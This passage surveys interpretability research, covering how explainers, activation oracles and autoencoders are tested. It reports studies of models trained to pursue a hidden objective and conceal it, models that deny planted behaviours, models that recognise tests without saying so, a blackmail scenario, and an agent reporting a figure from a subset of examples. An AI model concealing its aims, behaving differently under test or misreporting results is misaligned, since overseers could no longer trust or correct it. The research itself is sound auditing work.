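The silhouette score then measures whether heads in the same group are closer to each other than to heads in other groups. For one head it is

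s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.4, s is 0.75. If the two are the other way round, s is −0.75, and the head probably belongs in the other group. Averaged over all the heads in a circuit, the scores were as follows:

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
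|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups are better than random ones but mostly worse than the published ones. Overall, they are again no better than groups from a single pass. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published groups, which suggests that the test measures something real.

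The test scores how the agent groups heads, not how it describes them. An agent that correctly grouped three heads that copy names but described them as counting letters would get the same score. The test also covers only attention heads, so it leaves out the task about years, which depends partly on blocks of neurons. Two heads that barely affect the prediction could also look interchangeable because exchanging them changes little. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

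### Who chooses the experiments

Repeating an experiment shows whether its result is real, but not whether the experiment was a good test of the hypothesis or whether the agent passed over a different experiment that would have refuted the hypothesis.

Khan and colleagues give an example from a transformer that marks spam words. One of its components recognises each spam word separately, but HYVE's hypothesis was that it combines information from earlier tokens. The planned test was to patch the component and switch off one of its neurons, which was expected to reduce performance. Performance would drop if the component mattered for any reason, so even a repeatable drop would not be evidence that it combines information from earlier tokens.

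Such weak tests were common. People rated the soundness of HYVE's plans from 0 to 2, and GPT-5.4's plans averaged 1.71 while Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 1.24. But GPT-5.4 often could not carry out its plans, because 48% of its attempts to run code failed. On a circuit for mental arithmetic in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly described seven of the ten components, often because it mistook a signal that merely accompanied the answer for a cause of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and two partly right.

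An agent may also reach the right answer without a proper test. The researchers gave 31 of the artificial tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and let it choose its own method. It intervened on the network in 15 tasks and only observed it in 12. In the other four, it worked out the task from examples of inputs and outputs, without loading the network. Yet it identified the tasks as often as HYVE did, about 77% of the time. A high score therefore does not show that an agent's explanations came from its experiments, though checking its log can rule that out.

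The claim that people can repeat the experiments needs qualification. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, had an automated reviewer rerun the code of 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and ten by people. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. This count is strict, since a project failed if any of three reviews found a fault on any checklist item, and many faults were minor, such as missing software packages. In a more serious case, an agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 for its account of the acronym circuit, but the rerun gave 0.72, and the agent was found to have used only a subset of the examples.

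Repeatable experiments therefore address part of Hankins's worry about learned explainers. Someone who knows what patching does can see that the spam experiment was a bad test, and can run a better one, without understanding the agent or having already understood the transformer. Noticing a missing experiment is harder, because it takes some idea of what else the component might be doing, and the agent's hypotheses are likely to shape that idea. A large model would also require too many experiments for anyone to check one by one. Haklay and colleagues' agent needed thousands of tool calls for 143 components, most of them in small networks.

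## Testing explainers where the truth is known

Nobody can check every statement an explainer makes about a large network, but researchers can score it on questions whose answers they already know and use the score to judge how far to trust its other answers. They do not have to understand the target network to do this. Someone who trains a model to hide the word "leaf" knows what the model hides without knowing how its weights hide it. But a known answer is only useful if the explainer has to read the target to find it, and some widely used tests do not meet this condition.

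### Questions that the text already answers

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) re-examines six collections of facts that earlier researchers had used to test explainers. Each question is about something in the target's input. For example, the target reads a text that mentions a country, and the explainer receives the target's activations and a question about the country's currency. One explainer is a language model trained with LatentQA, the forerunner of activation oracles. The other, Patchscopes, needs no training. It inserts a single activation into a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and a copy of the target completes the sentence.

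For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the same language model the text and the question, but no activations. They also tried text inversion, which means rebuilding the input text from the activations. They trained a model to do this on 8.8 million passages, then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary language model that had no access to the activations. These are the shares of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B:

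| Question | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Original text only | Rebuilt text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
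| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With another model, Ministral-8B, answering from the text alone averaged 0.68, compared with 0.61 for LatentQA. LatentQA never saw the text, so it must have gotten some information from the activations. But it may only have recovered the text and then relied on its own training to answer that the United States uses the dollar. The explainer and the target were copies of one model and would have learned the same facts, so we can't tell from these questions which of them supplied the answer.

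To separate the two, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained targets on biographies of invented people, whom the explainers had never encountered. In one version, the facts about each person fitted the name, so the country of origin was often guessable. LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, it was right 3% of the time. When they made up the answers as well as the people, it was never right, although the target had learned the facts. Most of the 72% seems to have come from guessing. A model that saw only the text scored lower, at 36%, partly because it gave longer answers and the researchers counted only the first 20 tokens.

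They also reversed the test by teaching the made-up facts to the explainer but not to the target. A faithful explainer should have scored zero, but LatentQA named a person's favourite food correctly 45% of the time and their country 12% of the time. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but 45% is too high for guessing alone, so the explainer was presenting facts from its own training as if they came from the target.

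These results come from models with about 8 billion weights and from two early methods. The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues named the favourite foods of some invented people, so some explainers can score above zero. But an explainer's score means little unless the researchers also report how well the same model does without the activations.

### Secret words

The Taboo models make a better test, because the explainer cannot find each model's secret word in the text. The target receives the same message, such as "Hint me", whatever its secret is. With 20 possible words, an explainer that could not see the activations would be right at most one time in 20.

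*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests verbalizers on four ordinary models and three Taboo versions of each. The researchers trained the verbalizers to describe the activations of the ordinary models, then applied them to the Taboo versions without further training. The same text led to a different answer for each Taboo version, which text inversion cannot explain.

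*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* used 20 Taboo versions of each of four models. The verbalizer described the difference left after subtracting the original model's activation from the Taboo model's at the same token. Its descriptions named the secret word for most of the Taboo models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, where activations cannot depend on what the user writes, so what the verbalizer found there must have come from the model's training.

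The same researchers tested verbalizers on sums of activations for which the correct answer is a known word. For example, subtracting the activation for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" should give a result that resembles the activation for "queen". Across some 30,000 such combinations, 80 to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word, depending on the model, and the descriptions almost never named the subtracted word. A verbalizer that only free-associated from the words it detected would have had no reason to leave that word out. This is good evidence that verbalizers respond to the numbers they receive, at least when the answer is a single word.

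### Confidence in an oracle's answers

A user who does not know the secret needs a way to tell an oracle's right answers from its wrong ones. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five measures of confidence on the Taboo game, using four oracles with 8 to 27 billion weights. Each oracle answered 6,000 questions, one for each combination of 20 secret words, 100 messages to the target and three wordings of the question.

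A confidence measure is calibrated if, for example, answers with a confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. To measure how far the oracles were from this, the researchers sorted the answers into ten equal bands of confidence and computed

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in a band, N is the total number, and the other two terms are the share of right answers and the average confidence in that band. Suppose an oracle gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with a confidence of 0.3, of which 12 are right. In the first band the accuracy is 0.75, so the gap is 0.15, and in the second there is no gap. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

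A measure can have a low error without being useful. An oracle that is right 40% of the time could attach a confidence of 40% to every answer, which would not help anyone pick out the right ones. Torrielli and colleagues therefore also report the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, which is 0.5 if the confidence carries no information. The table gives the range over the four oracles.

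| Measure of confidence | Right answers | Calibration error | Chance of ranking right above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word the oracle wrote | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| A number from 0 to 100 written by the oracle | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
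| Relative probability of each of the 20 words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

Asking an oracle how sure it was did not help identify which answers were right. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. However, the probabilities the oracles assigned to five labels, from "very low" to "very high", did help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The oracles' activations therefore contain some information about uncertainty that does not appear in their written answers.

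Giving the oracle the list of 20 possible words helped most. When it answered freely, nearly all its wrong answers were either blank or words not on the list, such as "secret", "password" or "yes". In a third to a half of these cases, the oracle still gave the right word the highest probability of the 20. If a user kept only the more confident half of the answers chosen from the list, at least nine out of ten would be right.

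An auditor looking for an unknown aim has no such list. For that case, Torrielli and colleagues recommend checking whether repeated answers agree, which Bauer and colleagues did to filter out wrong answers. This requires 20 answers instead of one, although ten are nearly as good. Researchers can improve the calibration of this signal by adjusting how random the answers are, and they need only five known secret words to do so. But they would have to assume that an aim nobody planted behaves like a planted word. Even within the game, an oracle's accuracy could differ tenfold between secret words. One oracle was 41% accurate with activations from three quarters of the way through the target, but only 6% accurate with activations from the middle.

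### A model with a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the natural language autoencoder on a more complicated secret, a hidden objective that earlier researchers had given to a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. When companies train chatbots, they often use a reward model, a second network that scores the chatbot's answers. The hidden objective was to do whatever the chatbot believed reward models favoured, even when this was bad for users.

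The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a study, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. According to the documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

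The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the earlier work. It could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use a sparse autoencoder, the natural language autoencoder or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to report that the target was knowingly exploiting errors in reward models, not just find the chocolate.

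Agents with the natural language autoencoder sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and read descriptions of the target's activations that mentioned "known reward model biases". According to a 2026 summary by the website Noqta, agents with the autoencoder succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for the baselines.

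The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all of the training data, but not those that could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented documents. Agents with only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, so the autoencoder's descriptions were nearly a distraction. Agents with all the data did worse because they mostly looked for the cause in the later stage of training. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any condition. Its entries could reveal a liking for chocolate but not the idea of reward model bias that connected the habits.

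*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had used the same target with a different agent. That agent succeeded 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many agents working in parallel. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that results from the two agents are not directly comparable. In the earlier study, agents with a sparse autoencoder succeeded if the autoencoder had been trained on the target's own training data, and failed if the invented documents were left out of the autoencoder's training data. The natural language autoencoder was trained without such documents, which makes its success more impressive.

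However, its verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained what the target had learned from those documents. When a description mentions reward models, that information may have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. An auditor may not care, since the information is true of the target either way, and a verbalizer could be copied from a commercial model in the same way. But the source matters for the claim that the descriptions are faithful to the activations. Starting the verbalizer from a model without the hidden objective would test that claim better.

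The grading is another weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports using the rules from the earlier study, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a clause giving credit for evidence from inside the model because they had found that the old rules undervalued it. The change seems reasonable, but it favours the kind of evidence their own tool supplies. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rules until Claude agreed with them, then made no further changes, so the agreement on those reports is not an independent check of Claude's grading.

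The choice of layer also depended on prior knowledge. Earlier researchers had found signs of reward model bias just before the middle of the network, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the autoencoder there. When they trained autoencoders two thirds of the way through, as they usually do, the explanations mentioned some of the target's individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who knew nothing about this target might well have chosen the usual layer and missed the main finding.

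### When a good tool does not help

An explainer that does well on its own may still be of little use to an auditor. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 56 language models, each built to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering its users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Each model denies its behaviour when asked about it. An agent investigated the models with 13 sets of tools.

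The most effective tools used another language model to write a wide range of prompts for the target, so that the agent could see how the target behaved without looking inside it. According to Anthropic's announcement of the benchmark, tools for reading a model's internals helped mainly on the easier targets. Tools that gave accurate evidence when tested alone often failed to make the agent more successful. The agent might not use a tool enough, fail to pick out the useful parts of its output, or draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence.

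An explainer's accuracy on secret words is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help an investigation. The benchmark predates the natural language autoencoder, so it does not rule out that readable descriptions do better. The hidden-objective audit is some evidence that they do. But Sheshadri and colleagues also found that models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour. The target with the hidden objective had learned about reward models from invented documents, so that part of its secret may have been unusually easy to find. Models rewarded during training for not confessing were harder to audit.

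*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) scores the descriptions directly on tasks an auditor might face, such as noticing that a model has been misled by a hint or has made something up without saying so. The autoencoders improved on every test early in training but got worse at some of the auditing tasks with longer training. Someone who judged them by reconstruction alone would not have known when to stop training. Letting the autoencoder use activations from several layers and tokens at once improved the results.

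### Whether a model recognises a test

Whether a model recognises that it is being tested can change with each prompt, unlike a secret word, which stays the same in every conversation. This matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so counting only these remarks would have suggested that it recognised tests less often.

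Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions their autoencoder wrote for Opus 4.6 to look for cases where the model recognized a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and had another model judge whether any of their descriptions mentioned a test. If one did, they counted the whole transcript as aware. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions, which confirms that it could read the descriptions, but not that the descriptions were accurate. Nobody can observe whether a model thinks it is being tested, so the researchers made changes that should make recognition more or less likely and checked whether the measure rose or fell accordingly.

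The researchers compared tests with ordinary use. Of 50 transcripts of programmers working with Claude, the measure marked two as aware of being tested, and both were conversations about designing tests. The researchers treated about 5% as the level expected from noise. The measure exceeded that level on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Noqta gives the rate as about 16% for a test involving destructive actions in code and 26% for a coding benchmark. Anthropic puts it below 1% in conversations with Claude's ordinary users.

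They also steered the model by adding a direction to its activations. They computed this direction from the difference between a prompt about being tested and a similar prompt that did not mention testing. On all six tests, steering towards "being tested" raised the measure and steering away lowered it. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to sound more natural. For example, a chemistry question with four options became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

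The verbalizer could produce the same results in the comparisons with ordinary use and with rewritten prompts if it merely recovered text that looked like a test. That explanation fits the steering experiment less well, because the prompts did not change. The steering results show that the verbalizer detects a direction associated with being tested, though a steered model may also write different responses. Together, the three results make it likely that the descriptions contain information about whether the model recognises a test.

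They do not show that the percentages mean anything on their own. The percentages can rise when the thing they measure rises and still be on the wrong scale, because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled. Suppose each description has a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, and these mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one mistake in 50 descriptions is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. With 200 descriptions it would be about 18%, with no change to the model.

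The measure can also be too low. In one test, researchers check whether the model resorts to blackmail after it learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Mentions of being tested appeared more often in the model's responses than in the descriptions. These remarks took up a small part of a very long response, so the 50 random tokens usually missed them, and even the descriptions of tokens near the remarks did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare tests or versions of a test, and do not interpret a score of 20% as a 20% chance that the model recognises a test.

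Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing ground truth. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training taught the model to add the sign to its own answers without discussing tests in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7% of its answers to a well-known collection of exam questions and in 15% of ordinary conversations. When the researchers told the model in its instructions that it was not being tested, the rate fell below 1% on every collection they tried.

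They then tested whether other methods could predict the sign from the activations before it. A score of 0.5 would be guessing and 1 perfect. Across four collections, the best linear classifier had a median score of 0.66, and the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into words the model is likely to write, had 0.72. An activation oracle scored 0.63. The same model scored 0.58 with its oracle training switched off, so the training added very little. No method was reliable on all four collections. The researchers had built the methods for the original model, before it learned to use the sign. They did not test a natural language autoencoder.

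Baselines mattered again in one collection, where every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make". That word alone predicted the sign with a score of 0.97, so a method could have looked excellent without using anything else in the prompt.

The sign is also an imperfect label. It tended to appear where the original model would have said that a prompt looked like an exam question, but not where the model would have said that someone was testing its intentions. In tasks where the model used tools, the sign was rare even when the model was told in its instructions that it was being tested. Failing to predict the sign is therefore weaker evidence about recognizing safety tests than about recognizing exam questions.

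### Planted and natural traits

People planted the secret word, the hidden objective and the sign §, so they knew what to look for. Bricken and colleagues proposed using agents for such auditing games because a person can play each game only once before knowing the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for reliable statistics. Agents can repeat an audit hundreds of times, but the results still measure only how well an explainer finds traits that someone thought to plant.

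Natural traits may be harder to find than planted ones, and nobody knows which planted traits they resemble. This matters because AuditBench's audit results depended greatly on how the researchers had trained each behaviour into the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suspect that some information in a network cannot be put into words. For example, a model might have a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that a verbalizer could not describe.

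The researchers did trace one natural trait to its cause. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied in it, and before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found the same pattern in five conversations with five languages, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This suggested that some training examples had paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and the researchers later found such examples in the data.

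In that case the ground truth became known only after the explanation, so nobody could have fitted the explanation to it. But the researchers investigated because a reply in the wrong language is obvious. A trait that never shows in a model's replies would not prompt anyone to search the training data, and an audit that missed it would look the same as an audit of a model with no hidden traits.

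## Explanations that can be checked by proof

Most of the tests described so far rely on samples. Researchers delete a word, patch a head or plant a secret, and then have to assume that the explanation holds equally well in cases they have not tried. A proof can cover every case. Someone who relies on it has to trust the argument and the program that does the calculations, but not the person, learned explainer or agent that came up with the explanation.

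In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned an explanation of a very small network into proofs of this kind.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

The researchers trained 151 transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network had one attention head, no blocks of ordinary neurons and only about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

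Gross and colleagues used ordinary interpretability methods to work out how one of these networks finds the largest number, then confirmed that the others work the same way. The head gives larger numbers more attention weight, and each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. It then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, and the network outputs the one with the strongest copy. Given 12, 30, 20 and 31, the head puts about 77% of its weight on 31, 23% on 30 and almost none on the other two, so the network outputs 31.

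To get a guarantee from this explanation, the researchers wrote a program, C, that takes a network's weights and returns a number. They then proved by hand that, for every network with this architecture,

C(weights) ≤ accuracy over all inputs

Running C on a network therefore gives a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The proof consists of the argument, a record of the run, and some reasoning about rounding errors. People have to check the argument only once, however many networks they run C on. Since the argument is short compared with the record, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

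A bad explanation can make the bound too low to be useful, but the bound is still true, because C uses the network's actual weights and assumes the worst case wherever the explanation leaves open what the network does. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents the method as a way to evaluate explanations of a network's mechanism produced by any other method.

The simplest version of C uses no explanation. It runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs and counts the right answers, which gives the exact accuracy after about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. Hankins's claim that only understanding can give certainty is therefore false for a network this small, at least if the question is how often the network is right. But the method soon becomes infeasible as the inputs get longer. For a list of 20 numbers, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train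 GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

### Shorter proofs and looser guarantees

Knowing the mechanism allows C to skip most of the inputs. For example, Gross and colleagues proved that the network must get the input (12, 20, 31, 7) right if it gets certain simpler inputs right, such as (12, 12, 31, 7) and (20, 20, 31, 7). These simpler inputs contain the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other value. The proof works because the head averages the numbers it copies, so a mixture of 12 and 20 can't do more harm than the worse of the two. C then has to check at most about 64³ = 262,144 combinations of values. It also assumes the worst possible order, which weakens the result only slightly because the networks make almost no use of position.

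This proof takes about four million times fewer operations than trying every input, and it guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. The networks are actually right 99.92% of the time. The difference comes from inputs for which the proof could not rule out a mistake.

Even shorter proofs treat all sufficiently small numbers alike, because the head gives them little weight. For these proofs, C has to find the lowest value of a sum f(x, y) + g(y, z) without trying every combination of x, y and z. Suppose f is 10 when y is 0 and 0 when y is 1, while g is 0 when y is 0 and 10 when y is 1. The sum is always 10, but adding the lowest value of f to the lowest value of g gives 0, which is a valid but useless bound. If the researchers know that g depends mainly on y, they can add the average of g for each y to f before finding the lowest value, and the bound becomes 10. The table shows how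 much this trick matters.

| What C does | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Tries inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Treats small numbers alike | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Treats small numbers alike and uses the cheapest check of the attention weights | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The last proof saves hardly any computation overall, because the researchers found no efficient way to check the copying step. They think this is partly because they do not understand in detail how the network does the copying.

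The bounds also measure how faithful an explanation is, without requiring a known correct explanation for comparison. Some of the proofs replace the head's attention scores with a simpler table in which only the size of the attended number matters. Among the 151 networks, those whose actual scores were closer to this table tended to get tighter guarantees from proofs of the same length. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the fit of the table accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

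The method also works for longer lists. The type of proof that guaranteed 95.3% earlier guaranteed 94.1% for lists of five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for 20, and each proof took under two minutes.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle that Gross and colleagues report is the accumulation of small errors they cannot explain. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Its main pattern, higher scores for larger numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so C can leave out the rest of the product with little loss of accuracy. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take even less computation, but each simplification leaves a small error, and C has to allow for the worst possible combination of these errors. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

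For example, suppose 100 errors of size 0.01 have random signs. They mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.1 in size. But a proof that cannot show that they cancel has to allow for a sum of 1. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short, human-readable reason why such errors cancel. If so, a person could understand the main mechanism correctly and still be unable to write a short proof.

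The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one dictionary to rebuild the activations at many layers. Nobody would then have to write a new proof by hand for each network. The error bound at each layer depends on the one before:

error at this layer ≤ K × error at the previous layer + new error

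K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 3 and every layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound grows from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over four layers. The researchers tried the method on a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful bounds within single blocks of neurons but none for the whole model.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove a narrower result, a bound on the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders. They take a sentence, replace words with synonyms, and define a region that contains the resulting activations. A verifier then looks for a number δ such that no entry of any activation in the region differs from its reconstruction by more than δ. For GPT-2, the bounds were larger in later layers. A direct search also found larger errors there, so overestimation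 by the verifier doesn't fully explain the increase.

Taking the bound into account when training the autoencoder lowered the bound by about 90%. Even so, of the 20 dictionary entries most active for a sentence, only two or three were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 after rewording. Ladner and Althoff think this is partly due to GPT-2 itself, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next word 21% of the time. Current verifiers also cannot track a region through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built the region at each layer from the activations of reworded sentences. This makes the method partly dependent on a sample again.

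### How short a faithful explanation can be

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the model as well. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and its users may not know which ones.

The small transformers support the first part of this. "The network outputs the largest number" is a very short description, but for an average network it is false for about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. A description that was also correct for those inputs would have to include whatever the weights happen to do on them, and might not be much shorter than the weights themselves.

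But an incomplete explanation can still be trustworthy. The statement "the network outputs the largest number for at least 95.3% of inputs" is short, and it is exactly true of a network with that guarantee. Rudin's argument rules out a short explanation that is right about everything, but not one with a proven limit on how often it is wrong. Proving that limit still requires the model, because C has to read all of its weights.

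In *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book on theoretical psychology, the economist Hayek claimed that an explaining agent must be more complex than whatever it explains. He regarded explaining as a kind of classifying, and held that an apparatus for classifying objects must have a more complex structure than the objects. Lewis (2017) describes Hayek's main argument against reductionism as computational. According to *Beyond Complexity* (2011), the usual reading is that the mind can therefore never fully explain itself, and that people can only have an "explanation of the principle" for complex phenomena. Such an explanation identifies the kind of mechanism at work but lacks the detail to derive each result. For instance, someone who understands natural selection can explain why animals are adapted to their surroundings, but cannot derive the shape of a particular beetle.

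Hayek's claim concerns full explanation, while the argument behind C establishes one property of the network. The argument therefore need not contradict him, even though it is much shorter than the list of weights it is about. A simple program can also work through a huge number of cases if it has enough time, without holding them all at once, but Hayek could reply that such a program confirms a fact and explains nothing. People understand that these networks attend to larger numbers and copy them, which is an explanation of the principle in Hayek's sense.

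The proofs improve on Hayek's distinction by showing how much a principle can explain. Proofs that rely on the whole mechanism can account for about 70% of the inputs, and the rest depend on details that the principle leaves out. The proofs do not test whether Hayek was right about large networks, because the people who explained these transformers were far more complex than a model with 8,300 weights.

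### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, is trying to keep errors from accumulating by giving up certainty. Its researchers look for heuristic explanations, which treat quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason why they are related. For the 100 small errors above, such an explanation would give a total of about 0.1 instead of the worst case of 1. The estimate is wrong if the errors are related in a way nobody has noticed.

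Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, which reports on the organisation's work in 2025, describes a hypothetical model whose output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million samples in total, whereas sampling until a catastrophe occurs would take about 10¹⁸.

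ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that untried cases resemble the tried ones, though it has no formal definition of the term. Suppose a network has 2²⁰ possible inputs, the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and 100 trial inputs all give 1. Ordinary sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100 / 2²⁰, or about 0.0001, until someone gave a reason why the other inputs should also give 1.

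Its researchers conjecture that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network itself, that allows a mechanistic estimate at least as good as sampling for the same amount of computation. On average over the questions asked, the estimate should satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the outputs

in the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. With ε = 0.1, that means matching the accuracy of 100 random samples in the time of 100 runs.

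An algorithm, rather than a person, would read these explanations, which ARC expects could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. ARC also does not require the algorithm to be able to verify an explanation. Anyone using the estimate would then have to trust the procedure that produced the explanation, a kind of trust that compact proofs make unnecessary.

By the end of 2025, ARC had an algorithm that was competitive with sampling on some problems about random mathematical objects, and a proof sketch for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) completed the work on random networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, how activations vary separately and together. They prove that for wide enough networks, it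 can reach the same error as sampling with *n* times less computation, where *n* is the number of neurons per layer. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it outperformed sampling across a very wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

These networks were untrained, however, so they had no learned mechanism to explain. Earlier work on trained transformers with one to four layers was less successful. According to *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, methods that used the model's internals did better than simple sampling but worse than more sophisticated methods that only ran the model.

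Finding the explanation may be the hardest part. Michael Winer, speaking for himself in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which it must identify a network's structure and feed it into an estimate. He adds that most cryptographers believe someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. If someone scrambled a network's weights like this, no explainer given only the finished weights could recover the mechanism. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms.

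In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, says good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network. He puts the chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant at about 10%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to 12 months.

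### What a proof of accuracy leaves open

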